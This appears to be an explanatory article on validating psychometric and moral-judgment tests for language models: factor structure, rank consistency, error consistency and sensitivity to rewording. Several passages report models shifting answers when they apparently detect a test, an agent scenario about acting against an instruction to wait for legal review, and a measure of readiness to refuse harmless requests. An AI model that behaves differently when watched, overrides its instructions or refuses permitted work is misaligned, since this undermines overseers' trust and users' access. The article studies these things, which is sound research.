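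Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. When language models answered 29 personality and risk measures, the measures with few or no reverse-keyed items (items where agreement lowers the score) had an average correlation between items of 0.61 and reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.96. On measures with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the average correlation was about zero, and one measure had a reliability of −0.52. Reliability can be negative because a respondent who agrees with everything scores high on the forward-keyed items and low on the reverse-keyed ones. People's answers also became less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, but much less steeply.

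Meyer and colleagues didn't test moral judgment, but their method can also be used on moral tests where the correct answer is sometimes "wrong" and sometimes "not wrong". Ability raises accuracy on both kinds of item, while a tendency to condemn raises accuracy on the "wrong" items and lowers it on the "not wrong" ones. A negative correlation between the two accuracies would mean that models differ more in their readiness to condemn than in ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested models on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. If these two tests were halves of one scale, the same formula with the sign of ρ reversed would attribute about 85% of the differences between the models to a general readiness to refuse.

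### Why a matching structure can mislead

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared the factor structures of 37 language models with those of people on questionnaires about work. On a 17-item measure of engagement, the average similarity was 0.859 out of 1, compared with 0.764 for random loadings. Only 27 of the 37 models were clearly more similar to people than expected by chance. The models' answers did fit the human structure on a questionnaire about job performance, so the failures on personality tests don't extend to every questionnaire.

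Models can also produce the right structure by recognising what an item measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gives the example of an item about having "a forgiving nature", which is recognisably about agreeableness. Models' answers to established questionnaires clustered by trait, but the probabilities they assigned to possible replies in realistic situations did not, and in those situations the models could rarely identify the trait from the text. Moral questionnaires have the same weakness, because an item about respect for authority practically names the moral foundation it measures.

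### One component across 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotion, thinking style and values. For each questionnaire, they gave every model one score, based on the main way the models' answers differed. They then applied principal component analysis to the 45 scores, which finds the weighted combinations that capture the most variation. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%.

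If the 45 scores had been unrelated, each component would have accounted for only a few percent of the variance. But 32 of the scores had correlations above 0.5 with the first component, ignoring sign. The highest, 0.946, was for a questionnaire about empathy. The first component therefore accounts for about 89% of the variance between models on that questionnaire, and it also correlates with questionnaires on subjects such as mindfulness and the need for certainty.

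Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the Pinocchio dimension, because it seems partly to track how readily a model describes itself as having an inner life. They tested this by asking the models to answer as a typical human. If models disagree about an item mainly because some deny having experiences, that instruction should bring their answers closer together. The researchers built a second score from the items on which disagreement shrank, weighted by how much it shrank. This score had a correlation of 0.864 with the component.

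Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis also rated 300 items for properties such as how much inner life they describe and how socially desirable it is to agree with them. Models that scored high on the component tended to endorse the inner-life items and reject the socially desirable ones. When the analysis included all six rated properties, social desirability had the stronger link, with a standardized coefficient of −0.41 against 0.23 for inner life. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component, which leaves much of what it tracks unknown.

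A general habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation, because it would have linked every item to the component in the same direction. The researchers suggest that the pattern comes from developers training models to be agreeable and to avoid posing as human, but they note that models from the same company can score far apart. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.3, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. The study has no human sample that answered all 45 questionnaires, so nobody knows how large the first component would be in people.

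*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Salecha and others in which models gave more socially desirable answers as a questionnaire went on. The shift reached 1.2 human standard deviations and was larger in more capable models. Those researchers attribute it to the models detecting that they are taking a test. But Plisiecki and colleagues sent each item in a separate request, so the link with social desirability doesn't depend on a model seeing many items in a row.

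On moral tests, the socially desirable answer is usually also the correct one, so a model that reliably gives it will score well without having to judge the case.

### Do a model's moral choices follow any ranking?

Someone who weighs moral considerations should be able to rank them, at least within one kind of situation. The ranking should be transitive, meaning that if they judge A worse than B and B worse than C, they also judge A worse than C. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five language models for transitivity between January and April 2026.

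The researchers used short descriptions of violations of seven principles: authority, loyalty, fairness, liberty, sanctity, and care for people's bodies and for their feelings. In each question, a model chose which of two violations was morally worse. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and the researchers presented each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each of the five models, or 60 sets in all. The researchers read each model's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2" directly, so they didn't need repeated runs.

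| Test | What the 21 probabilities must allow | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | One ranking that it follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Random utility | A fixed mixture of rankings, one of which the model draws for each choice | 13 of 60 |

Random choices would pass the weak utility test about once in 416 attempts. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to choose one principle from each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking of the seven principles. These models' choices are therefore far from random.

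The order of the options may explain some of that regularity. A model that always chose the first option would pass perfectly if the pairs always listed the principles in the same order. When the researchers swapped the two options in every pair, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weak utility test on 10 of its 12 sets and the high certainty test on six.

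People's moral choices also shift with the order of the options, but earlier research with similar descriptions found that people's choices were transitive. All five models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might make their choices more consistent.

Averaging hid most of the disorder. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the random utility tests. All four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people do. A small example shows how this can happen:

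| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The choices in the first set form a cycle, with A judged worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A. Those in the second set form the reverse cycle. Yet the average gives a consistent ranking of A, B and C that the model followed in neither set. The average also passes the random utility test, which both sets fail. Any ranking that puts A as worse than B and B as worse than C also puts A as worse than C. So in a mixture of rankings, the probability of judging A worse than B, plus that of judging B worse than C, minus that of judging A worse than C, can't exceed 1. In the first set, the total is 1.4.

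An earlier test gave a more favourable result. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) asked 39 models, most of them from 2024 or before, five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose one of 100 combinations of answers to the five questions. The combinations were limited by a kind of budget, so changing one answer meant changing others. In economic theory, if the choices never contradict one another, some set of preferences can explain them all.

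No model was perfectly consistent, so Seror compared each one with simulated respondents who chose at random from the same options. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of these simulations, while chance alone would produce about two. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The seven models' estimated ideal answers were between 2.2 and 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 5. A model that always picked the combination closest to neutral would be very consistent without weighing moral considerations, so passing this test is weak evidence of moral preferences.

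### Four conditions for a coherent policy

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent monitors an industrial site and finds a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review. In another, it can sell an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and in the third, it has to decide how openly to answer a bank customer's question about data. The researchers accepted either choice in the basic version of each dilemma and asked whether the agent's decisions met four conditions:

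- Stability: rewording the situation doesn't change how often the agent acts.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the agent acts more often, less often or equally often, but doesn't swing back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the agent nearly always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- Pareto viability: if new facts make one option better for everyone and the authorities permit it, the agent takes it.

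Each job had five wordings, five levels of stakes and three versions of the facts, for a total of 10,500 trials per model. The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on the four conditions, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero. No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and success in one job didn't predict success in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data question.

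The models usually responded to rising stakes in an orderly way, with a monotonicity of at least 0.9 in 22 of 27 cases. Low decisiveness was a more common problem, with six of the nine models scoring below 0.2 on the data question. In the worst case, rewording the situation changed how often a model acted by 99 percentage points.

A high score doesn't mean that a model chose well. On the data question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details and Kimi K2.6 usually withheld them, but they scored 0.81 and 0.80. Despite its high score, Claude took the better option in only about 72% of the cases where everyone involved agreed on it (a Pareto viability of 0.43).

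Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for their results, and their data fit both. A model may have a stable policy that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no policy apart from its reactions to particular wordings. In the factor model's terms, either there is a trait η with a large error ε, or there is no η. They tested no people, so we don't know how far human decisions would meet the same conditions.

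### Differences between models and processes inside one

A clear factor structure across many respondents may not describe what happens inside any of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden made this argument about people, and it also applies to language models. Suppose three models have average harshness ratings of 2, 3 and 4 for lying, and the same for disloyalty. The two ratings correlate perfectly across the models, so a factor analysis will find a single trait of harshness. But suppose that within each model, any prompt that makes it half a point harsher on lying also makes it half a point milder on disloyalty. Then the correlation within each model is −1. The single trait correctly describes how the models differ, but no model contains a mechanism that makes it harsher or milder about both.

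The Pinocchio dimension may likewise record differences in how developers trained 50 models without corresponding to any single process within them. Differences between models can also be stable when their scores are not. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values of twenty models with scenarios that had no correct answers. The models largely kept their rank order when the researchers changed the role, topic, language or temperature, although scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Such scores can support a claim that one model is more traditional than another, but not a claim about how traditional either is compared with people.

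Some comparisons with people mix the two kinds of structure. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an item about being inventive. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4, so the trait explained 36% of the variation between people but about 6% of the variation between one system's repeated answers. If one person could answer the questionnaire 100 times without remembering it, the small changes in their answers might not show the Big Five structure either. A fairer comparison would use many separately trained models, each counted as one respondent, as Meyer and colleagues did.

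### The dispute over using human tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones for it. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. They also object that many studies were almost certain to find a "human-like" profile. People's average Big Five scores are close to the middle of the scale, and a system that gives the same answer to every item also scores near the middle once the scorer has flipped its answers to the reverse-keyed items. Finding such a profile is therefore weak evidence that a model has a personality.

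Others think that human tests can be useful if researchers validate them again for language models. In *AI Psychometrics* (2024), Pellert, Lechner and colleagues argue that models pick up traits, "metaphorically speaking", from their training text, and that questionnaires about personality, values and moral foundations can help to diagnose those traits. Serapio-García and others set out a validation procedure in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave each model two personality tests 1,250 times, varying the instructions and adding short biographies. They then checked whether the scores were reliable, agreed with related measures, differed from unrelated ones and predicted other outcomes. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge), Serapio-García presents this as a way to validate any evaluation of AI.

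Both sides want evidence of validity but disagree about what it can show. When the variation in answers comes from biographies, a human-like structure shows that the model can play many characters convincingly. That is useful for shaping how a chatbot behaves. It is weaker evidence about the model's own dispositions, because a system that has learned which traits go together in people could produce the same structure.

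Strict invariance often fails between human cultures too. When psychologists find unequal intercepts in two countries, they look for items that work equally in both, or make only comparisons that don't need equal intercepts, rather than conclude that people in one country lack the trait. This is a good reason not to treat one failed test as proof that a trait is missing. But models' failures on personality questionnaires are more basic. In many models, answers to opposite items move together when they should move in opposite directions, and adjusting a few intercepts would not fix that.

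These failures may not carry over to moral judgment, because a scenario about a broken promise doesn't ask respondents to describe themselves, as "I worry about things" does. But Wasson and colleagues used such scenarios, and most of their models' rankings still changed when the two options swapped places.

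## Do models and people go wrong on the same items?

Factor analysis needs many respondents, but researchers can compare one language model with one person by looking at which items each got wrong. Suppose the woman and the model each miss five of the fifty scenarios, so both score 90%. Her five might all involve disloyalty to a friend, which she judges more harshly than most people do. The model's five might all be long scenarios in which the deciding fact comes early. These mistakes suggest different causes, so a researcher would expect the two to fail on different items in the next test.

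### Measuring shared mistakes

Two respondents who are usually right will agree on most items even if they have nothing else in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed a measure called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Two respondents agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is

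expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is then

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

It is 1 if the two respondents succeed and fail on exactly the same items, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two respondents each get 90 of 100 scenarios right, and on 86 scenarios they are either both right or both wrong. The agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so κ = 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22. They share three of their ten mistakes, compared with one expected by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when accuracies are equal, a κ of 0.22 is what we would see if one respondent copied the other's results on 22% of the items and answered the rest independently.

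Even with 100 scenarios, this is weak evidence. Two respondents whose mistakes were unrelated would share three or more about 6% of the time, and the 95% interval for κ runs from about −0.06 to 0.50. The fifty-scenario test gives even weaker evidence, because with five mistakes each, κ can take only six values, and each additional shared mistake raises it by 0.22.

κ becomes uninformative as scores approach 100%. Klein and colleagues point out that κ is always 0 if one respondent is perfect and the other isn't, and undefined if both are perfect. Unequal scores also limit how high κ can go. If a model gets 98% and a person 80%, κ can't exceed 0.15, even if the person made every one of the model's mistakes. A low κ between a very accurate model and an ordinary person may therefore just reflect the difference in their scores.

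Klein and colleagues recommend using items that people get right half the time, because κ then shows how much a model's results copy people's, regardless of the model's accuracy. Such items are hard to find on a moral test with yes-or-no answers and a majority-vote key, because at least half of people match the majority on every item by definition. Their accuracy can be 50% only if opinion is evenly split on every item, which makes the key arbitrary. Items with an answer key set by experts, but with which many people disagree, would suit the method better.

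### Why people have to be compared with each other

Geirhos and colleagues first used error consistency to study vision. Ten people and several image-recognition networks identified objects in 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, did no better, with a κ of 0.066 with people. The κ between the two networks was 0.711.

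A κ of 0.068 between networks and people looks low because people reached 0.331 with each other. If two people had typically reached only 0.07, the same result would have meant that the networks resembled people as much as people resembled one another. Klein and colleagues later reanalysed data of this kind with confidence intervals and found that the gap between people and networks remained, but many differences between networks were too small to distinguish from noise. Results from object-recognition networks are not direct evidence about moral judgment, but a moral comparison needs the same human baseline.

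Geirhos and colleagues argue that making the same mistakes is necessary but not sufficient for using the same strategy. Two computer programs can sort a list by different steps and always produce the same output. However, making the same mistakes is necessary only when the mistakes are systematic. Two people who reason identically but slip at random when tired would have a κ near 0. Researchers should therefore also check how far each respondent repeats their own mistakes when they answer the items again.

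### Missing easy items and passing hard ones

Person-fit statistics compare a respondent's right and wrong answers with the items' order of difficulty for a whole group. If the fit is perfect, someone with r correct answers gets the r items people find easiest right and misses all the others. Psychologists call this a Guttman pattern, after Louis Guttman. Hardly anyone follows it exactly, but most people come fairly close.

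The statistic G counts the pairs of items in which the respondent missed the easier item but got the harder one right. If five scenarios are ordered from easiest to hardest and a model gets only the second, fourth and fifth right, G is 5, because the model passed three scenarios harder than the first and two harder than the third. With r correct answers on J items, the largest possible G is r(J − r), here 3 × 2 = 6. Dividing G by this maximum gives G*, which is 0.83 for this model and 0 for a perfect Guttman pattern.

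Person fit can be more informative than κ when a model makes few mistakes. A model with five mistakes on fifty scenarios has 225 pairs that could be out of order. If its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people find the scenarios, G* would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. A G* of 0.2 would therefore be fairly good evidence that the model tends to make mistakes on the scenarios people find hard.

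Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, used person fit to look for students who cheat with chatbots. They had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answer two tests twenty times. One was the 22-question chemistry test that Zeinfeld and colleagues also used, and the other had 20 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam. For each chatbot, they mixed its 20 sets of answers with those of 380 people and calculated four person-fit statistics.

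All three chatbots missed easy questions and passed hard ones significantly more than people did, on both tests and by all four statistics. Strugatski and Alexandron didn't match chatbots with people who had the same score, which matters for G because its maximum depends on the score. On a 20-question test, the maximum is 100 for someone with 10 right and 36 for someone with 18 right. But another of the statistics, ZU3, compares each respondent with what is expected at their total score. It gave the same result, so a difference in scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

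The differences faded as chatbots made up more of the sample. When chatbots supplied a quarter of the answers, ZU3 no longer distinguished any chatbot from people. This is partly because the researchers ranked the questions by difficulty using everyone's answers, so the chatbots influenced the ranking used to judge them. The number of people had also fallen from 380 to 60, which makes any difference harder to detect. A study of moral judgment should rank the questions using only people's answers.

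The chatbots also differed from one another on three of the four statistics on each test, so they don't share a single pattern. Part of their misfit probably comes from the diagrams in both tests, which also seemed to give chatbots trouble in Zeinfeld and colleagues' study. Moral scenarios in plain text would remove that cause.

### Everyday norms and shared errors

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared errors more directly, on a subject close to morality. It combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. It used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario had about 40 ratings.

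The models had a different task, which was to predict the average American rating to two decimal places. The researchers averaged five predictions per scenario. GPT-4.5 missed the human average by a mean of 0.68 points, closer than any of the 555 people. When the researchers rounded its predictions to whole numbers, like the people's ratings, it still beat 553 of the people. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by 0.76 points, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.87, and each beat at least 98% of people before rounding.

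Reporting the average beats almost everyone on a test of this kind, so the percentiles are weak evidence that models understand norms better than people do. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is more an estimate of a shared standard than a personal preference. They are partly right, since people who rate singing on a bus do think about how others would react. But someone can find kissing at the cinema perfectly acceptable and know that most people disapprove.

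The models' errors are more informative. For each scenario, the researchers subtracted the human average from each model's prediction and correlated these signed errors between models. The correlations ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini. When one model rated a behaviour as more acceptable than people did, the others tended to do so too. The table shows eight of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 made its largest errors, with each model's error in points.

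| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |
| Run in one's own room | 5.15 | +2.88 | +1.99 | +2.70 | +1.07 |
| Drink water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |
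| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

All four models misjudged the first six scenarios in the same direction, although GPT-5 was almost right about reading in class. Strimling and colleagues suggest that "mumble" has negative connotations in most texts, even though mumbling is the most considerate way to speak in a cinema. They also suggest that films and books make kissing at the movies look more acceptable than people sitting nearby find it. For reading in church, they think the models failed to account for people reading hymns and scripture there. That can't be a limit of language models in general, since GPT-5 rated reading in church as more acceptable than people did.

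### Could the errors be in the human averages?

Every model's error is measured against the same human averages, which are estimates. If the 40 people who rated a scenario were unusually strict, all four models would look too lenient on it, and this alone would make their errors correlate.

We can estimate by how much. Let s be the standard error of the human average, and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of two models' errors. If the models' own errors were unrelated, noise in the human averages would give a correlation of

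r = s² / (σ₁σ₂)

Most of the agreement must come from the models, because noise alone would produce weaker correlations than those observed. The median standard error was 0.32. If errors follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, which puts the standard deviation at about 0.85 for GPT-4.5 and 0.95 for Gemini. Dividing the squared standard error (0.10) by the product of these standard deviations (0.81) gives the correlation expected from noise, about 0.13, while the observed correlation was 0.60. For GPT-5 and Claude, the expected correlation was 0.09 and the observed one was 0.29. Even if every scenario had the largest standard error in the study, 0.53, noise would produce correlations of only 0.25 to 0.35, depending on the pair of models, and every pair's observed correlation was higher than the one expected for that pair.

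The models' errors may correlate at least partly because the models use the scale in the same way, rather than because they misunderstand the same situations. A later study by the same research group found that models spread their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's averages. If the four models did this too, they would all rate acceptable behaviour too high and unacceptable behaviour too low, and their errors would correlate even if they understood every scenario. This can't easily explain the errors on kissing at the movies, which people rated almost exactly in the middle of the scale. But it could account for a good part of the overall correlation, and correcting for each model's wider spread before correlating the errors would show how much.

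The study's design also rules out a human baseline for shared errors. People's deviations from their own average cancel out on every scenario, so people can't all be wrong in the same direction. To find out whether people share the models' errors, researchers would have to ask them to predict the average too. People may well make shared mistakes on that task, since psychologists have long known that whole groups can misjudge what their members think.

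### Norms in ninety societies

A follow-up, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings.

The models made societies look too similar. On average, the differences they predicted between societies were 43% to 49% of the real size. Their predictions also matched poorly with which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The average correlations were between 0.23 and 0.33, and correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers only raised them to between 0.26 and 0.40. No model recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire,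 whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

GPT-5 had been closer to the average than 99% of Americans in the first study. Here it was closer than 55% of a society's respondents, averaged over the 90 societies, and only 5% in one of them. The averages for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude were 46%, 58% and 82%. The two studies' figures aren't strictly comparable, because the scenarios and the rating scale had changed and most respondents were students. But the drop is large enough to show that GPT-5's first result depended heavily on asking about the United States. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because each respondent was rating behaviour in their own society. An American asked about Rwanda and Vietnam might do worse than any of the four models.

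The models also tended to do well and badly on the same scenarios. Across scenarios, the three newer models' accuracy at ordering the societies correlated at 0.70 to 0.77. All four models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Some overlap is inevitable, because nobody can predict differences between societies that hardly differ. But accuracy was higher for behaviour that people considered vulgar even after Eriksson and colleagues allowed for how much societies differed. They suggest that people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, these models go wrong where there is little text to learn from. A person who has lived somewhere picks up its rules about talking without reading about them. Eriksson and colleagues caution that the prompts might not have brought out everything the models had learned.

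### Missing moral content and seeing too much of it

Models and people can also make different kinds of mistakes. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 people who had labelled tweets, Reddit comments and passages from news articles. Both groups identified which of the five moral foundations, such as care or loyalty, each text expressed. On average, people missed 52.7% of the moral content and the models missed 19.4%. But people were less likely to see a foundation that wasn't there, doing so 10.1% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the models.

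People might miss more moral texts than the models do because they are more cautious about calling something moral. Signal detection theory separates caution from the ability to tell moral texts from others. It assumes that each text gives an impression of moral content, that the impressions for moral and other texts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that a respondent applies the label when the impression passes some threshold. By a rough calculation from the average rates, the two curves are 1.2 standard deviations apart for people and 1.9 for the models. If people lowered their threshold until their false alarm rate matched the models', they would still miss about 41% of moral texts, so caution explains only part of the difference.

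This result depends on the answer key, however. Skorski and Landowska had no independent record of what the texts expressed, so they estimated the true labels from the annotators' answers. Their statistical model gives more weight to annotators it finds reliable, much as cultural consensus theory does. They also included each language model as an annotator. The news passages had only about 1.3 human labels each, so a language model that labelled them all would have supplied over 40% of the labels used to estimate the true ones. That could make the language model look considerably more accurate than it is. The tweets and Reddit comments had between three and four human labels each, and people missed far more than the language models there too, which makes the result more credible.

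Using a different answer key can reverse the result. Skorski and Landowska report that, in their earlier work, models detected less moral content than expected when a text counted as moral if even one annotator had flagged it. The models' advantage also disappeared on the broader question of whether a Reddit comment had any moral content at all. With misses and false alarms weighted equally, people averaged 75% on that question and the models scored between 62% and 74%.

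Skorski and Landowska also had an independent expert check posts in which a model detected much more moral content than people had, and the expert agreed with the model in most cases. In one of these posts, the writer asked whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator", and no annotator had labelled the post as moral. The check can't show what people saw and the models missed, because it covered only posts of this kind. Detecting that a post raises a question of authority is also only a first step towards judging that question well.

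### What different mistakes can establish

If a model and a person reliably fail on different items, they arrive at their answers differently. The difference may lie outside moral judgment, such as in how well each understands the test's wording, so researchers have to read the items to find the cause.

People also differ from each other, perhaps more on moral questions than in recognising pictures. A socialist and a conservative who both score 90% may share hardly any mistakes. Suppose a model's κ with people averages 0.22. If pairs of people with similar scores average 0.25, the model's mistakes differ from a person's only slightly more than another person's do. If those pairs average 0.6, the model is making a pattern of mistakes that people generally don't make. Researchers therefore need κ values for many pairs of people, including pairs from different backgrounds, before they can interpret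 the model's κ.

On some tasks, models and people make similar mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and language models on everyday problems about cause and effect. Both failed in similar ways when changing a single word changed the correct answer. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and prompt format, gemma-4-12b's answers matched individual people's answers about as well as people's answers matched each other's. People's accuracy was also moderately stable when they saw the problems again, with a correlation of 0.60, so inattention can't explain all their mistakes. The researchers considered whether some participants had used chatbots to answer, which would make people and models look more alike than they are. Any online study of moral judgment now has to rule out this possibility.

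Shared mistakes can still come from different processes, because a model trained on human writing could learn people's mistakes from it. Two respondents can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared people with five models on judgments of whistleblowers. The models reproduced some of the overall results but attributed kinder and less hostile motives to the whistleblowers than people did. In four of the five models, attributing a whistleblower's actions to rivalry was also less closely related to the rating of their character than it was in people. Comparing only the final ratings would have missed both differences.

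Models also share many mistakes with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on general multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong often chose the same wrong answer, especially if both were accurate overall. Shared training text could cause this, but so could a faulty answer key, because better models will more often agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. On a moral test with a majority-vote key, every strong model may "fail" a scenario because the models make the same mistake or because most people are mistaken. κ is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the scenario and argue about who is right.

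## Do scores respond only to what is morally relevant?

Comparing mistakes can show that a model and a person differ, but not why they answered as they did. To find that out, researchers change one feature of an item and check whether the answers change. If a verdict depends on which answer option comes first, something other than the morality of the case is affecting the score. Psychologists call score differences from such sources construct-irrelevant variance.

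A respondent can fail this kind of check by changing an answer when nothing morally relevant has changed, as when "Case 1" becomes "(A)", or by keeping an answer when a morally important fact has changed, such as whether a prisoner is guilty. In the second case, the answer probably depended on the words that stayed the same.

Repeating the test won't reveal either failure, because a model that always picks the second option will get the same score every time.

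### New labels for the same options

In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto later wrote a program that generated such dilemmas for language models, and concluded that the models shared several human preferences, such as saving people over pets. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated the work, starting with a small model, Llama 2 7B.

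With the original labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2", Llama's valid answers split 53% to 47%. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", it nearly always chose (B) or declined to choose, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always chooses (B) shouldn't appear to have any preferences. Oh and Demberg traced the apparent preferences to Takemoto's program, which hadn't balanced the order of the options. Saving the larger group was the first option in 75% of the dilemmas between a larger and a smaller group, and saving the pets was the first option in 75% of those between pets and people. A model that always picked the first option would therefore seem to prefer larger groups to smaller ones and pets to people.

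Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and tested more models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of dilemmas. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B had more consistent preferences, but many differed from those Takemoto had reported. The models did much better on scenarios without conflicting values, where they stayed accurate when the prompt changed. Labels seem to matter most when a model doesn't strongly favor either option.

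The human preferences in this work come from the original experiment, and nobody tested people on the relabelled versions. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Retelling the same quarrel

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 then judged every version by choosing one of five verdicts, which included blaming the narrator, the other person or nobody. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the core conflict.

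Small edits, such as to the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is hardly more than noise, because the models gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of posts when they judged the same text again. Shifting the point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts.

Point of view may be relevant, though. People who tell their own story may leave out the worst parts, so a careful reader might trust a neutral account more. These versions also dropped the forum's vocabulary, which the models may have used to decide what standards to apply. Comparing the models with people would help settle how much the verdict should change, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't give people the rewritten posts.

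Changing the instructions affected verdicts even more. On a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, prompts that differed only in details such as whether the verdict or the explanation came first produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others because the researchers chose equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts. The sample therefore probably contained more cases where nobody was at fault, and verdicts on those were the least stable.

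Newer models have done better on a much smaller test. For *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) wrote ten pairs of scenarios, with the two scenarios in each pair differing only in wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 each gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs, whether or not they reasoned first. But a model that changed its verdict on a quarter of such pairs would still have about a 6% chance of giving matching verdicts on all ten. No people took this test either.

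### A bias towards "no"

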